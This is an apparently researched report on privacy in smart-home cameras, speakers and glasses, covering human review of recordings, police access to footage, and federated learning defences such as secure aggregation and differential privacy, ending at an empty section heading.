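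*Ring security cameras gave every employee 'full access' to all customer video* (Barr, 2023) quotes a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint alleging that before 2017 every Ring employee had "full access to every customer video". According to the law firm Hunton, the FTC said that thousands of employees and contractors had unrestricted access.

According to the FTC, one Ring employee spent several months watching thousands of recordings of women in places such as their bathrooms and bedrooms, and stopped only after a colleague found out. Ring later restricted access, but it had monitored its staff so poorly that it could not tell how many others had done the same.

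In its terms of service and privacy policy, Ring claimed a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development". A parent who bought a camera to check on a sleeping child was unlikely to read that phrase as permission for a contractor to watch the bedroom. The FTC alleged that the terms and policy did not give adequate notice, and that until January 2018 Ring did nothing else to tell customers about human review or get their consent, even when it used their videos to train algorithms.

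Ring settled the case in 2023 for $5.8 million, and the FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds. The settlement covered both staff access to videos and break-ins to about 55,000 US customers' accounts. The order required Ring to delete videos and face templates it had obtained before 2018, along with any models and algorithms it had derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully.

### How a speaker records the wrong conversation

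A smart speaker holds the last few seconds of sound in memory while a small model scores how closely they resemble its wake word. If the score is above a threshold, the speaker starts uploading audio. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer real commands but uploads more sounds that aren't the wake word, the same trade-off as in face recognition.

False triggers are hard to avoid because the wake-word model checks for the word so often. At ten checks a second, it makes 864,000 a day, so even one error in 100,000 would activate the speaker about nine times a day. The maker can use a larger model on its servers to confirm the wake word, but only after the speaker has sent the audio out of the house.

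In 2020, Daniel Dubois and colleagues at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played 134 hours of television shows twice to popular smart speakers to measure false triggers. The speakers had as many as 0.95 false triggers an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some devices, one false trigger in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch a couple of sentences. The same year, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found more than 1,000 sound sequences that woke speakers by mistake. Alexa responded to "unacceptable" and "election", and Siri to "a city".

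Makers have updated their software since then, and television characters probably talk more per hour than most families do, so the results are only a rough guide to how often a current smart speaker activates by mistake at home.

### The people who listened

Makers had people review some of these recordings to find the software's errors. Reviewers listened to each clip, typed what the person said and noted whether it included the wake word. They were bound to hear private conversations that nobody meant to record, because false triggers were among the errors the makers wanted to fix. The work also benefited users, because a model trained on the corrections should wake by accident less often.

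Most users learned about the reviewers from the press in 2019. Bloomberg reported that some Amazon workers reviewed as many as 1,000 Alexa clips in a shift. The Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 leaked Google Assistant clips and judged that 153 of them, about 15%, began without a wake word, although leaked clips may not be typical. An Apple contractor told The Guardian that reviewers regularly heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex.

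Apple said reviewers heard less than 1% of daily Siri activations, and Google said its reviewers heard about 0.2% of clips. Even at 0.2%, reviewers would hear two million recordings from a billion requests.

| Assistant | Change after the 2019 reports | Later legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon let users opt out of human review | $25 million penalty in 2023 over children's recordings |
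| Siri | Apple suspended reviews, then resumed them with its own employees for users who opted in | $95 million class-action settlement in 2025 |
| Google Assistant | Google paused reviews, then limited them to users who had agreed to let it keep audio | $68 million class-action settlement, announced in January 2026 |

Apple's opt-in protected customers by default, even those who had never heard of the reviewers, whereas Amazon's customers had to know about the reviewers and find the setting to opt out.

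The Siri and Google Assistant suits both concerned recordings that began without a wake word, and neither company admitted wrongdoing. The Alexa penalty followed charges by the FTC and the US Department of Justice that Amazon kept children's voice recordings "forever" and undermined parents' requests to delete them. In July 2025, a federal judge in Seattle allowed Alexa users to bring a nationwide class action over unintended recordings.

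### An audit of the privacy controls

In *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026) examined how easily people can control what these assistants keep. In September and October 2025, they set up Google Home on a Home Mini speaker, Alexa on an Echo Dot and Siri on a MacBook, using new accounts so they would see the default settings.

Three evaluators gave each assistant 0, 1 or 2 points on seven measures of usability, such as whether a user can undo a change. They scored the assistants the same way on the ten principles of Canada's private-sector privacy law, then met to settle their differences. Three young adults also tried four tasks on each device: turning off voice history, finding out how the company shares data, deleting stored commands and checking that a change had taken effect.

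| Measure | Google Home | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Privacy principles, out of 20 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Combined score, out of 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Average time to turn off voice history | 95 seconds | 103 seconds | 140 seconds |

The combined score averages the first two rows after dividing each by its maximum. One more point on any criterion would have put Google Home ahead of Siri, so their order means little.

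All three assistants got full marks for discoverability because the evaluators checked only whether the main menu showed a way into the privacy settings. Participants had more trouble finding the settings. Google keeps the switch for voice history in the user's Google account, away from the speaker's settings. Apple puts "Improve Siri & Dictation", the switch that lets it store and review recordings, under "Analytics & Improvements", outside the main Siri menu.

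Participants completed the other three tasks fastest on Alexa, but turning off voice history could take up to 36 hours to have any effect. Amazon also kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the user deleted them or set up automatic deletion. These two findings are more useful than the timings, which come from only three people. De Clark and colleagues examined settings screens and policies but did not try to verify what happened to recordings on the companies' servers.

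### Labelling pictures from homes and glasses

Robot vacuums learn to avoid objects such as shoes and cables from thousands of pictures in which people have labelled those objects. In 2022, MIT Technology Review obtained 15 screenshots that test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 had taken inside homes in 2020. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child lying on a hallway floor. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted them in private online groups.

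iRobot said the vacuums were not consumer models, that the people testing them had signed agreements, and that each machine carried a bright green sticker warning of video recording. It also said it would end its relationship with the company responsible for the leak. Several testers later told the magazine that they had not expected people to look at the pictures. They had given more explicit permission than an ordinary customer does, but it did nothing to stop workers from passing the pictures on.

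Smart glasses are harder to cover with any agreement because the wearer also records other people. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi that labelled footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. According to ClaimDepot's *Meta AI glasses lawsuit alleges private footage secretly sent to overseas workers*, which is based on a later legal complaint, workers watched clips and tagged what they saw with words such as "cars", "lamps" and "people".

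The workers described seeing people change clothes and use the bathroom, and some clips showed financial information (Hong, 2026, *Feeding the beast*). Meta says it automatically blurs faces in the footage it collects, but workers reported that the blurring did not work (MediaPost, *Meta Sued For Using Smart Glasses To Collect X-Rated User Content*).

Fortune (2026) reports that the footage came from wearers who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. Buyers who sued Meta in a California federal court in March allege that it advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while hiding the human review. Both accounts could be true, since a wearer might agree to AI training without realising that a person would watch the video.

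On 31 August, the plaintiffs widened the case to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses but had been recorded by them. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to the recording has not agreed to let workers overseas inspect it. Meta told Fortune, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them". In September, more than 70 people brought similar claims, according to The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026).

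### Facebook photos and face recognition for glasses

Another suit against Meta concerns photos that people posted online, not footage from the glasses. Two parents and their children filed the proposed class action in a federal court in Illinois in September 2026. According to a summary of the complaint by the identity-verification company Sumsub (2026), they allege that Meta used Facebook and Instagram photos of users and non-users to train and test NameTag, a face-recognition system for its glasses. They also allege that Meta trained its image generators on such photos and created biometric data in the process.

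NameTag would turn a face in front of the glasses into a template and compare it with stored ones. Accounts differ on where the stored templates would be. The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, citing Wired, describes a database on the wearer's phone that can receive updates from Meta. A release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, which Orange Leader carried, refers to biometric information that Meta stored from Facebook and Instagram pictures. A database that Meta filled from its social networks might allow the glasses to name a passer-by, which they could not do with a database limited to the wearer's friends.

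Evidence outside the complaint also supports NameTag's existence. EPIC's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (2026) links to a June Wired report that found the code on millions of phones. According to The A.V. Club, Meta had not switched the feature on. The code shows that Meta had prepared for face recognition, but it does not show which photos Meta used for training.

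The plaintiffs want $5,000 for each reckless or intentional violation and $1,000 for each negligent one. Meta told Wired that the suit "is without merit and misrepresents" its work, and that the company has been transparent about using people's information to build AI products. In April, more than 70 advocacy groups had asked Meta to abandon NameTag, warning that stalkers and abusers could use it to identify strangers in public.

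### How police get doorbell footage

The simplest way for police to get a clip is to ask the camera's owner. Ring let them do this through its app until January 2024. It brought requests back in September 2025 as Community Requests, which WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* (2025) describes as a partnership with Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras. An agency posts a request in the Neighbors app, and owners decide whether to send anything.

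Ring also planned to take requests through Flock Safety, which runs number-plate cameras for police. Owners would have been able to view these requests anonymously and ignore them, according to IoT M2M Council's *Flock partners Ring on neighbourhood safety*. Ring cancelled the plan in February 2026 after a public backlash, but in a statement reproduced by FlowingData (2026), it attributed the decision to the time and resources involved. It said the integration had never launched and no customer's video had gone to Flock.

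Police can also go to Ring without the owner's agreement. Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* gives these figures for 2019:

| Ring's response | Search warrants | Subpoenas |
|---|---|---|
| Provided everything requested | 287 | 48 |
| Provided part of it | 136 | 22 |
| Provided nothing | 113 | 92 |
| Total | 536 | 162 |

Ring provided at least some information for 79% of warrants but only 43% of subpoenas, which in the US often do not need a judge's approval. Legal demands rose by 65% in 2021, and more than 85% of them were search warrants, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Under guidelines that Ring still published in July 2026, police could obtain video with a warrant but not with a subpoena, and the company said it objected to overbroad demands.

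In an emergency, Ring may give police footage without a warrant or the owner's consent. Amazon told Senator Markey in 2022 that it had done so 11 times that year. EFF (2024) doubts that Ring and the police can be trusted to decide what counts as an emergency. The exception is easiest to justify when someone's life is in danger and the owner cannot be reached, but the owner has no chance to object before Ring shares the footage.

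### What the new encryption changes for police

Ring's new default encryption should reduce what the company can give police. According to Slashdot's *Ring Says New Encryption Limits What It Can Give Police*, which summarises a report by The Verge, a legal demand would produce account information and encrypted footage. Police could preserve a clip, but that would not restore a key Ring had already deleted.

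Ring keeps its copy of the keys for the first 24 hours. The company says it can use them only for features the owner has turned on, but it is an open legal question whether a court could order it to use them for an investigation.

Ring may also still be able to open older clips after an account switches encryption modes. Ring says that changing the mode affects only new recordings. If the same applies to accounts leaving the old default, and a household stores its videos for 180 days, the longest period Ring offers, Ring could open some of its clips for almost six months after the switch.

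Encrypting video also does not determine what happens to face templates. Hale (2026) reports in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* that Ring already faces a proposed class action over its Familiar Faces feature. When Markey asked whether Amazon shares face-recognition data with law enforcement, including the Department of Homeland Security, Amazon referred him to its guidelines without answering yes or no.

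End-to-end encryption closes the first-day gap, but Consumer Reports points out that police can still serve a legal order on the owner. The owner then at least learns of the investigation, while a neighbour or courier in the clip may never find out.

### The argument over sharing

Ring argues that its partnerships help police solve crimes. Footage can be valuable in individual cases, such as the Arizona abduction in which investigators recovered video from a Google Nest doorbell. In Britain, The Police Foundation's *Police must embrace digital citizen evidence or risk losing public confidence* (2026) reports that nearly a third of adults have a smart doorbell, and calls for a national approach to the recordings people send in. Victims who offer police clear video and hear nothing back have good reason to lose confidence in them.

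Critics object to the surveillance that Ring's network as a whole makes possible. Fortune (2022) reports that Los Angeles police asked Ring users for footage of Black Lives Matter protests in 2020, and that 2,161 law enforcement agencies had joined Ring's Neighbors app by 2022. EFF's *Amazon Ring Cashes in on Techno-Authoritarianism and Mass Surveillance* (2025) questions why Ring revived police requests for footage when violent crime in the US was near historic lows. In *Ring = ICE*, the campaign group Fight for the Future fears that footage will reach immigration agents, but it also calls the new encryption "a big security improvement".

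Evidence on how much the cameras help police is limited. In 2020, NBC News asked 40 US police agencies that had partnered with Ring whether the footage had led to arrests. Thirteen said it had led to none, 13 confirmed some, and most of the others did not know. Arrest counts also leave out cases where footage clears a suspect or narrows down the time of a burglary, and they do not show whether police would have solved the same cases by knocking on doors.

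### Ring Neighbours in the UK

Ring launched Neighbours, the UK version of its neighbourhood service, on 21 October 2026. Anyone can join for free, even without a Ring device (Eastern Eye, *Amazon's Ring Takes Aim at Neighbourhood WhatsApp Groups*, 2026). Members can post safety alerts, local news and appeals for lost pets. The launch includes Search Party for Dogs, which enlists owners of participating cameras to help find a missing pet (Wilmot, *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*, 2026).

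In the US version of Search Party, Ring's software looks for a lost dog in recordings from nearby cameras and alerts a camera's owner to a possible match, and the owner decides whether to share the clip. Ring's video search can already look for people by description in one owner's recordings. In a letter to Ring, US congressman Krishnamoorthi (2026) cites a message to employees stating that Search Party was "first for finding dogs" and that such features would expand to "zero out crime in neighborhoods".

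Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, warns of a similar danger in the British launch. In *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (2026), he writes that community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance. UK police who want footage from Ring itself have to submit a legal demand through Amazon's portal for European forces, but they don't need one for a clip that a resident has posted to the whole neighbourhood.

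## Keeping recordings on the device: local processing and federated learning

On-device processing analyses a recording on the device that made it, without sending it to a cloud server. If the company never receives the recording, its staff cannot watch it and police cannot get it from the company's servers. Most home products that analyse recordings locally still send some data elsewhere.

### What stays at home and what leaves

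A phone can recognise a face without relying on a data centre. *An Efficient Industrial Federated Learning Framework for AIoT* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a face-recognition network that takes up less than 10 MB of storage and needs about 233 million arithmetic operations per picture. A phone chip can do that many in a fraction of a second.

Apple's HomeView, a smart display announced in October 2026, recognises up to six people by face or voice. Miller (2026) reports in *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* that each person needs a registered personal device that is on the home's Wi-Fi and was recently unlocked. Unlike owners of Ring or Google Nest cameras, a HomeView owner therefore cannot enrol a courier from a video clip. The display still has to analyse a guest's face to determine that the guest is not enrolled.

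HomeView does this work in Apple's Secure Exclaves, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*. An exclave is an isolated part of the device with its own small operating system. In ambient mode, software in the exclave analyses the sound or picture, discards it and passes on only a short result, such as that it recognised an enrolled person. In active mode, apps can receive the full sound and video, but only after a controller has confirmed that the indicator light is on and has been visible for long enough. Apple promises in its announcement, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing*, that the data "cannot be accessed by the main operating system, apps, or Apple".

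If the design works as Apple describes, an intruder who took over HomeView's main operating system could learn who was in the room and when, but could not secretly record them. The isolation is not perfect. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) reports that a security team plans to present a way to run its own code inside exclaves on Apple's newest devices.

HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's system for cameras from other makers, analyses video at home but stores it in the cloud. According to Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, the camera sends each motion clip over an encrypted local connection to a home hub, an Apple device in the house. The hub decrypts the clip and checks it for anything significant. If it finds something, it encrypts the clip with a new random key and uploads it to iCloud. The household's face library, which includes names and pictures of each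 person's face, also goes to iCloud. End-to-end encryption protects the clip keys and the face library, so Apple should be unable to open either.

New features can weaken the privacy of a local design by moving some processing off the device. In June 2026, Apple announced that its Home app would write text descriptions of camera clips and let owners search them (MacRumors, *Apple to Add AI Video Descriptions and Smarter Notifications to Home App*, 2026). Cult of Mac reports that this processing happens partly on the owner's device and partly in Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers designed to delete each request after answering it, and concludes that the feature "doesn't come at the expense of privacy". The risk is probably small if the servers work as intended, but the household now depends on computers outside the home that can read the data while they process it.

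Where Google's familiar face detection stores face data depends on the camera. According to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, newer Nest cameras keep face data in internal memory, along with clues such as body size and clothing colour. Older Nest models store face data in the cloud. Google says this data is encrypted and that the company does not access it, but does not explain who holds the key. Walmart's onn cameras, which work with Google's service, also store face data in the cloud.

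Keeping the template in the camera gives limited protection if the video leaves the device. Google stores subscribers' footage in their accounts, and a clear clip is enough to make a new template. By contrast, Google says that face matching and gesture controls on the Nest Hub Max, a smart display, do not send video from the device.

Alerts also leave the home, usually through Apple's or Google's notification servers. In December 2023, US Senator Ron Wyden disclosed that governments had demanded notification records from both companies. Even without the text of an alert, its time and recipient can show when something set off a camera.

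Local processing gives little protection against someone who breaks into the device. The login flaw in TP-Link's Tapo camera, for example, would have been just as useful to an intruder if the camera had done all its own face matching. Local processing also doesn't protect members of a household from each other. Everyone in a Google home except young children can open the shared face library, and checking up on a partner is easier with a written summary of each visit than with hours of video.

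### How federated averaging works

Makers used to improve their software by collecting recordings and paying people to label them. Federated learning is an alternative in which devices train a shared model by sending model updates in place of raw data. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning for Internet of Things*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A server selects some devices and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
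2. Each device adjusts the weights using its own recordings.
3. Each device sends its new weights, or the changes to them, back to the server.
4. The server combines them into a new shared model and begins another round.

The standard way to combine them is federated averaging:

w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (n_K/n)w_K

Here w_k is the set of weights from device k, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples across all K devices in the round. Suppose devices in three homes train on 100, 300 and 600 clips and return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one weight. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The server does the same for every other weight.

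Devices can send updates less often by training for longer between rounds, but their models may then become less alike. For example, if a family's camera records the same five faces in the same hallway all year, its model adapts to them and gets worse at recognising other people. Averaging several such models can produce a model that performs poorly.

The recordings also need labels. In a face library, the owner supplies them by tapping a name, and a fingerprint lock can treat a successful unlocking as a sign that the print belonged to the right person. A speaker has no similarly easy way to detect that it woke by mistake, which is one reason companies used human reviewers.

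### Tests on faces, fingerprints and voices

Ding and colleagues developed one of the earlier systems for face recognition on connected devices. They first trained a network conventionally on 5.8 million public photographs of 85,742 people, mostly European and American. They then used federated averaging to adapt it to East Asian faces with 20,551 private pictures of 4,998 people. They used the pictures of 3,000 of these people for training and the rest for testing.

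Azezew, Alehegn and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserved Federated Learning with Attention-Based Aggregation for Biometric Recognition*, divided FVC2004, a public fingerprint collection, among 20 simulated devices. They compared federated averaging with a method that weights each device by a score of how useful its update looks, regardless of how much data it has. If e_k is the score for device k, its weight is

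α_k = exp(e_k) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_K))

One possible score is the negative of the device's training error. Two devices with errors of 0.5 and 1.5 would then get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, even if the second device had far more fingerprints.

The table shows the accuracy reported in both studies. The face figures are accuracy at a false match rate of 0.1%, while the fingerprint figures are overall verification accuracy, so the two columns are not comparable.

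| Training method | Faces (Ding and colleagues) | Fingerprints (Azezew and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Public photographs only | 64.32% | – |
| Each device alone | 67.15% | 76.64% |
| Federated averaging | 72.83% | 81.64% |
| Score-based weighting | – | 84.13% |
| Score-based weighting with added noise | – | 83.30% |
| All data on one server | 73.58% | 79.97% |

Federated training beat training on each device alone in both studies. In the face study, it also came within one percentage point of central training, but only when it started from a model the researchers had already trained centrally. Without that model, accuracy after 20 rounds was zero. The public photographs used for the earlier central training came from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection that Microsoft withdrew in 2019 after criticism that the people in it had not consented. Federated learning protected only the pictures used for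 the final adjustment, not the millions used in the earlier training.

The fingerprint results are harder to interpret because central training scored lower than federated averaging, although it has access to all the same data and would normally do at least as well. The researchers may have tuned it less carefully, or the differences may be partly chance. Even the best method got about one decision in six wrong, which would be unacceptable for a lock. Score-based weighting could also disadvantage people with worn or unusual fingerprints, because the model makes more errors on their devices and the weighting may then give those devices less influence.

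Neither experiment ran on real cameras or locks. Ding and colleagues calculated the theoretical computing load and estimated that training would need 35 MB of memory. Phones easily have that much available, but the microcontroller in a small sensor often has less than 1 MB.

Communication can be a larger obstacle. Ding's network has 1.2 million weights, or 4.8 MB at four bytes each. Downloading and uploading it in each of 20 rounds would use about 190 MB per device. Judging by its layer sizes, the network in the fingerprint study has more than seven million weights, or about 30 MB. Five of the 20 devices took part in each of the 100 rounds, so an average device would take part in 25 rounds and transfer about 1.5 GB. By comparison, that device's share of the fingerprint pictures would occupy less than 3 MB at the resolution the researchers used.

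Nguyen and colleagues list lower network use among the benefits of federated learning, because devices do not have to upload their data. That may be true of cameras with months of video, but for fingerprints, sending the model back and forth can take hundreds of times as much data as sending the pictures. *A Survey on Privacy Preservation Techniques in IoT Systems* (2025) points out that the overhead grows with the size of the model and the number of devices, and that energy use is also a problem for low-power devices.

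Wake words suit federated learning better because the models that detect them are small. In *Federated Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2019), David Leroy and colleagues simulated a group of smart-speaker users with recordings of volunteers saying "Hey Snips". They estimated that each user would need to upload only about 8 MB in total for the model to reach its target accuracy.

The best-known deployment of federated learning on real devices is Google's phone keyboard, which uses it to predict the next word. This deployment shows that the method can work across very large numbers of devices. But phones take part only when they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. A battery-powered doorbell is rarely plugged in and has much less computing power than a phone.

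### How an update can reveal a recording

Model updates may look meaningless, but they can contain an exact copy of the data behind them. Consider a single artificial neuron that receives an input x with three numbers. It multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant b, called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

To train the neuron, the device calculates gradients, the rates at which the error, L, changes with each weight and the bias. Let g be the rate at which L changes with z. Changing b changes z by the same amount, so the gradient for b is g. Changing w₁ changes z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is g × x₁. Dividing the gradient for w₁ by the gradient for b gives x₁.

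Suppose a device trains on one three-pixel image and sends the server a bias gradient of 0.2 and weight gradients of 0.1, 0.04 and 0.16. The server can divide each weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the original pixel brightnesses, which are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8.

Now suppose the device adds a second example, with input (0.1, 0.6, 0.4) and a bias gradient of 0.1. It sums the gradients from both examples and sends 0.3 for the bias and 0.11, 0.10 and 0.20 for the weights. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives about (0.37, 0.33, 0.67), a weighted average of the two inputs. With 50 different pictures, the average is usually an indistinct blur.

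Training for several steps before sending the update does not always protect the data. If the device trains on one example by plain gradient descent, each step adds another multiple of the same input to the first layer's weights, so division still recovers that input. With many examples, the update mixes their inputs, and the mixture becomes more complicated at each step because the weights keep changing.

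Division works only for fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every input and has a bias. Modern image networks start with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights all over the picture. To attack those, an attacker can use gradient inversion, searching for training data that would have produced the update. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), by Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han, introduced a version in which the attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradients it would produce, and repeatedly adjusts the noise to bring those gradients closer to the real ones. The noise can eventually turn into the original picture.

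### What gradient inversion achieves in practice

An honest-but-curious server runs the training correctly but tries to extract what information it can from the updates. How much it can extract depends heavily on how many pictures went into each update. Jonas Geiping and colleagues showed in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that an attacker could reconstruct single pictures well, even from deep networks. With a batch of 100 tiny pictures, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed what was in the original.

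Some stronger results relied on information a real server might lack, such as the correct label of every picture or internal statistics the network computes during training. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2025), Jiacheng Du and colleagues tested leading attacks under more realistic conditions and found that success depended heavily on the training set-up, the type of network and any processing of the update before the device sent it. They concluded that the attacks were limited, fragile and easy to defend against.

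Pengxin Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025). They considered searching for a matching picture the most practical attack, although its results were poor. Attacks that use an image generator needed too much additional information, and those that alter the model were easy to detect. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 publications, is more cautious. It lists gradient leakage among the weaknesses of federated learning and notes that keeping data on devices does not by itself provide a formal privacy guarantee.

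These positions are compatible, because an attack that usually fails on large batches can still succeed against a device with only a few recordings, and a formal guarantee has to cover that device too.

A malicious server can do much more because it designs the model that the devices train. In *Robbing the Fed* (2022), Liam Fowl and colleagues added a layer to the model that separates the pictures in a batch. Suppose a device has three pictures with average brightness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The server sets one neuron to respond only to pictures brighter than 0.4, and another only to those brighter than 0.6. The first neuron's gradients then contain information from the second and third pictures, while the other neuron's gradients contain information from only the third. If the server designs the layer so that any picture activating both neurons affects them equally, subtracting one set of gradients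 from the other leaves only the second picture's contribution. Division then recovers that picture exactly. With enough neurons, the method works on much larger batches.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a device could check the model for suspicious layers like these. But *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024), by Kostadin Garov and colleagues, describes an attack designed to pass such checks, which recovered data from batches of up to 512 pictures. It is therefore still unclear whether devices can reliably detect a malicious server.

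The company that runs the training server for a home product often also writes the firmware. It could get the recordings without gradient inversion by sending out an update that uploads them. Malicious-server attacks are more relevant when an outsider breaks into the training server but cannot change the firmware, or when a separate company runs the training.

### When a device holds one person's face

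Mixing many pictures gives less protection if they all show the same person. During training, a face-recognition network usually has an extra last layer with one row of weights for each person. This layer compares the vector the network computes from a picture with every row and estimates how likely the picture is to show each person. After training, the system discards the layer and uses the vector as the template.

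During training, the gradient for the correct person's row is (p − 1) × f, where f is the face vector and p is the model's probability for that person. Suppose f is (0.6, 0.8) and p is 0.3. The gradient is then −0.7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (−0.42, −0.56). A server that reverses the signs and scales the result to length 1 gets (0.6, 0.8), which is the person's template.

If the phone trains on 50 photographs of its owner, the server receives a blend of 50 vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The blend may be a better template than any single photograph would give, because averaging reduces the effect of differences in lighting and expression. The server could then try to rebuild the face with template inversion methods that researchers have demonstrated.

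In Ding and colleagues' method, each device creates its own version of this layer, trains it with the rest of the network and never uploads it. This requires no extra communication, and an attacker who wants to run the full network has to guess the missing layer.

The researchers tested the defence against the 2019 attack. The attack recovered pictures from an unprotected network but produced only noisy ones when the last layer stayed private, even though the researchers gave the attacker the correct starting values for that layer. They used pictures of handwritten digits because the attack has difficulty with detailed pictures even without a defence. This made the test fair to the attacker, but the result does not establish how well the method protects faces. Keeping the last layer private also does not stop an attacker from using division at an earlier fully connected layer that has a bias.

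A private last layer can create a training problem, too. A phone that has pictures of only one person could get a perfect score by giving every face the same vector. FedFace, a 2021 system for phones that each hold only their owner's face, addresses this by having the server push different owners' vectors apart. The server must therefore receive those vectors, which are effectively templates.

### Secure aggregation

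Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of many updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of devices shares a random number, called a mask. One device adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

Suppose devices A, B and C have updates of 5, −2 and 4. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share 10.

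| Device | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 7 + 3 | 15 |
| B | −2 | − 7 + 10 | 1 |
| C | 4 | − 3 − 10 | −9 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The server can calculate that the updates add up to 7, but not that A's was 5. Real systems choose masks from a very large range and let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked update looks random.

If C loses its connection after the devices have agreed on their masks, the numbers from A and B add up to 16, although their updates add up to 3. The other 13 comes from masks that C's number would have cancelled. Practical protocols therefore split the secret behind each device's masks among the other devices. If a device drops out, enough of the others can together help the server remove the leftover masks.

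This increases the amount of data each device sends. In the protocol that Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each device sent 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection, for a group of 1,024 devices and updates of about a million numbers. That increase is manageable for a wake-word model but would be a heavy load for the fingerprint network.

The sum protects people only if enough honest devices contribute to it. If B and C reveal their updates to the server, it can subtract them from the sum to find A's. A malicious server could also fill a round with fake devices, or send every device except its target a broken model that produces an update of zero. In each case, the server can recover the target's update from the sum even though the protocol works correctly. Devices can guard against the broken-model attack by checking that they all received the same model.

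Secure aggregation can also conflict with methods that evaluate each update separately. In Azezew and colleagues' system, the server computes a score for every device, which it cannot do from the sum of the updates alone. With secure aggregation, the devices would have to compute their own scores, and the server would have to trust those scores.

### Differential privacy

Someone can still study the trained model even if the updates are perfectly hidden. A large enough model may memorise unusual examples, and an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's recordings were in the training data. Differential privacy, which Yilmaz and colleagues applied to Wi-Fi measurements, can also limit these leaks.

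Let D be the data of everyone who takes part, and D′ the same data without one person. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In other words, taking one person out cannot change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. Most systems for training neural networks use a slightly weaker version, which adds a very small number δ to the right-hand side.

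The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1, and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour's recordings were in the training data. After seeing the model, the observer could be at most 73% sure if ε is 1, but up to 99.97% sure if ε is 8. Customers therefore can't judge how much protection a company's differential privacy gives them unless the company states ε.

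Federated systems usually apply differential privacy in two steps. The first, clipping, limits how much any one device can influence the result. If an update u has a length |u| greater than the limit C, the device multiplies the update by C/|u|. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). In the second step, the server or the devices add random noise in proportion to C.

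How much the noise reduces accuracy depends largely on how many devices take part. In a network of 1.2 million weights, the size of the one in the face study, an update clipped to a length of 1 and spread evenly over all the weights changes each by about 0.0009. If the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight in the sum of the updates, averaging over 100 devices reduces the noise to 0.01, about 11 times as large as the change. With 10,000 devices, the noise is 0.0001, about a ninth of the change. Differential privacy is therefore much more practical for a company with a million speakers than for a housing association with 100 door cameras.

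In the fingerprint study, adding noise reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point with only 20 devices. Azezew and colleagues list a noise setting of 0.5, but ε also depends on the clipping limit, the number of rounds and how many devices take part in each. Such a small loss of accuracy with so few devices could mean the protection was weak.

Google has shown that differential privacy can be practical in large systems. In 2023, it reported that it had trained and released more than 20 keyboard models this way, but only two also used secure aggregation. The models predict words, and nobody has published a comparable deployment for faces or fingerprints.

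The privacy guarantee also depends on whose data D′ leaves out. As with Wi-Fi sensing, a guarantee for one recording weakens as recordings of the same person add up. Even a guarantee for each device would not fully protect a courier recorded by a hundred different doorbells.

### Trusted hardware

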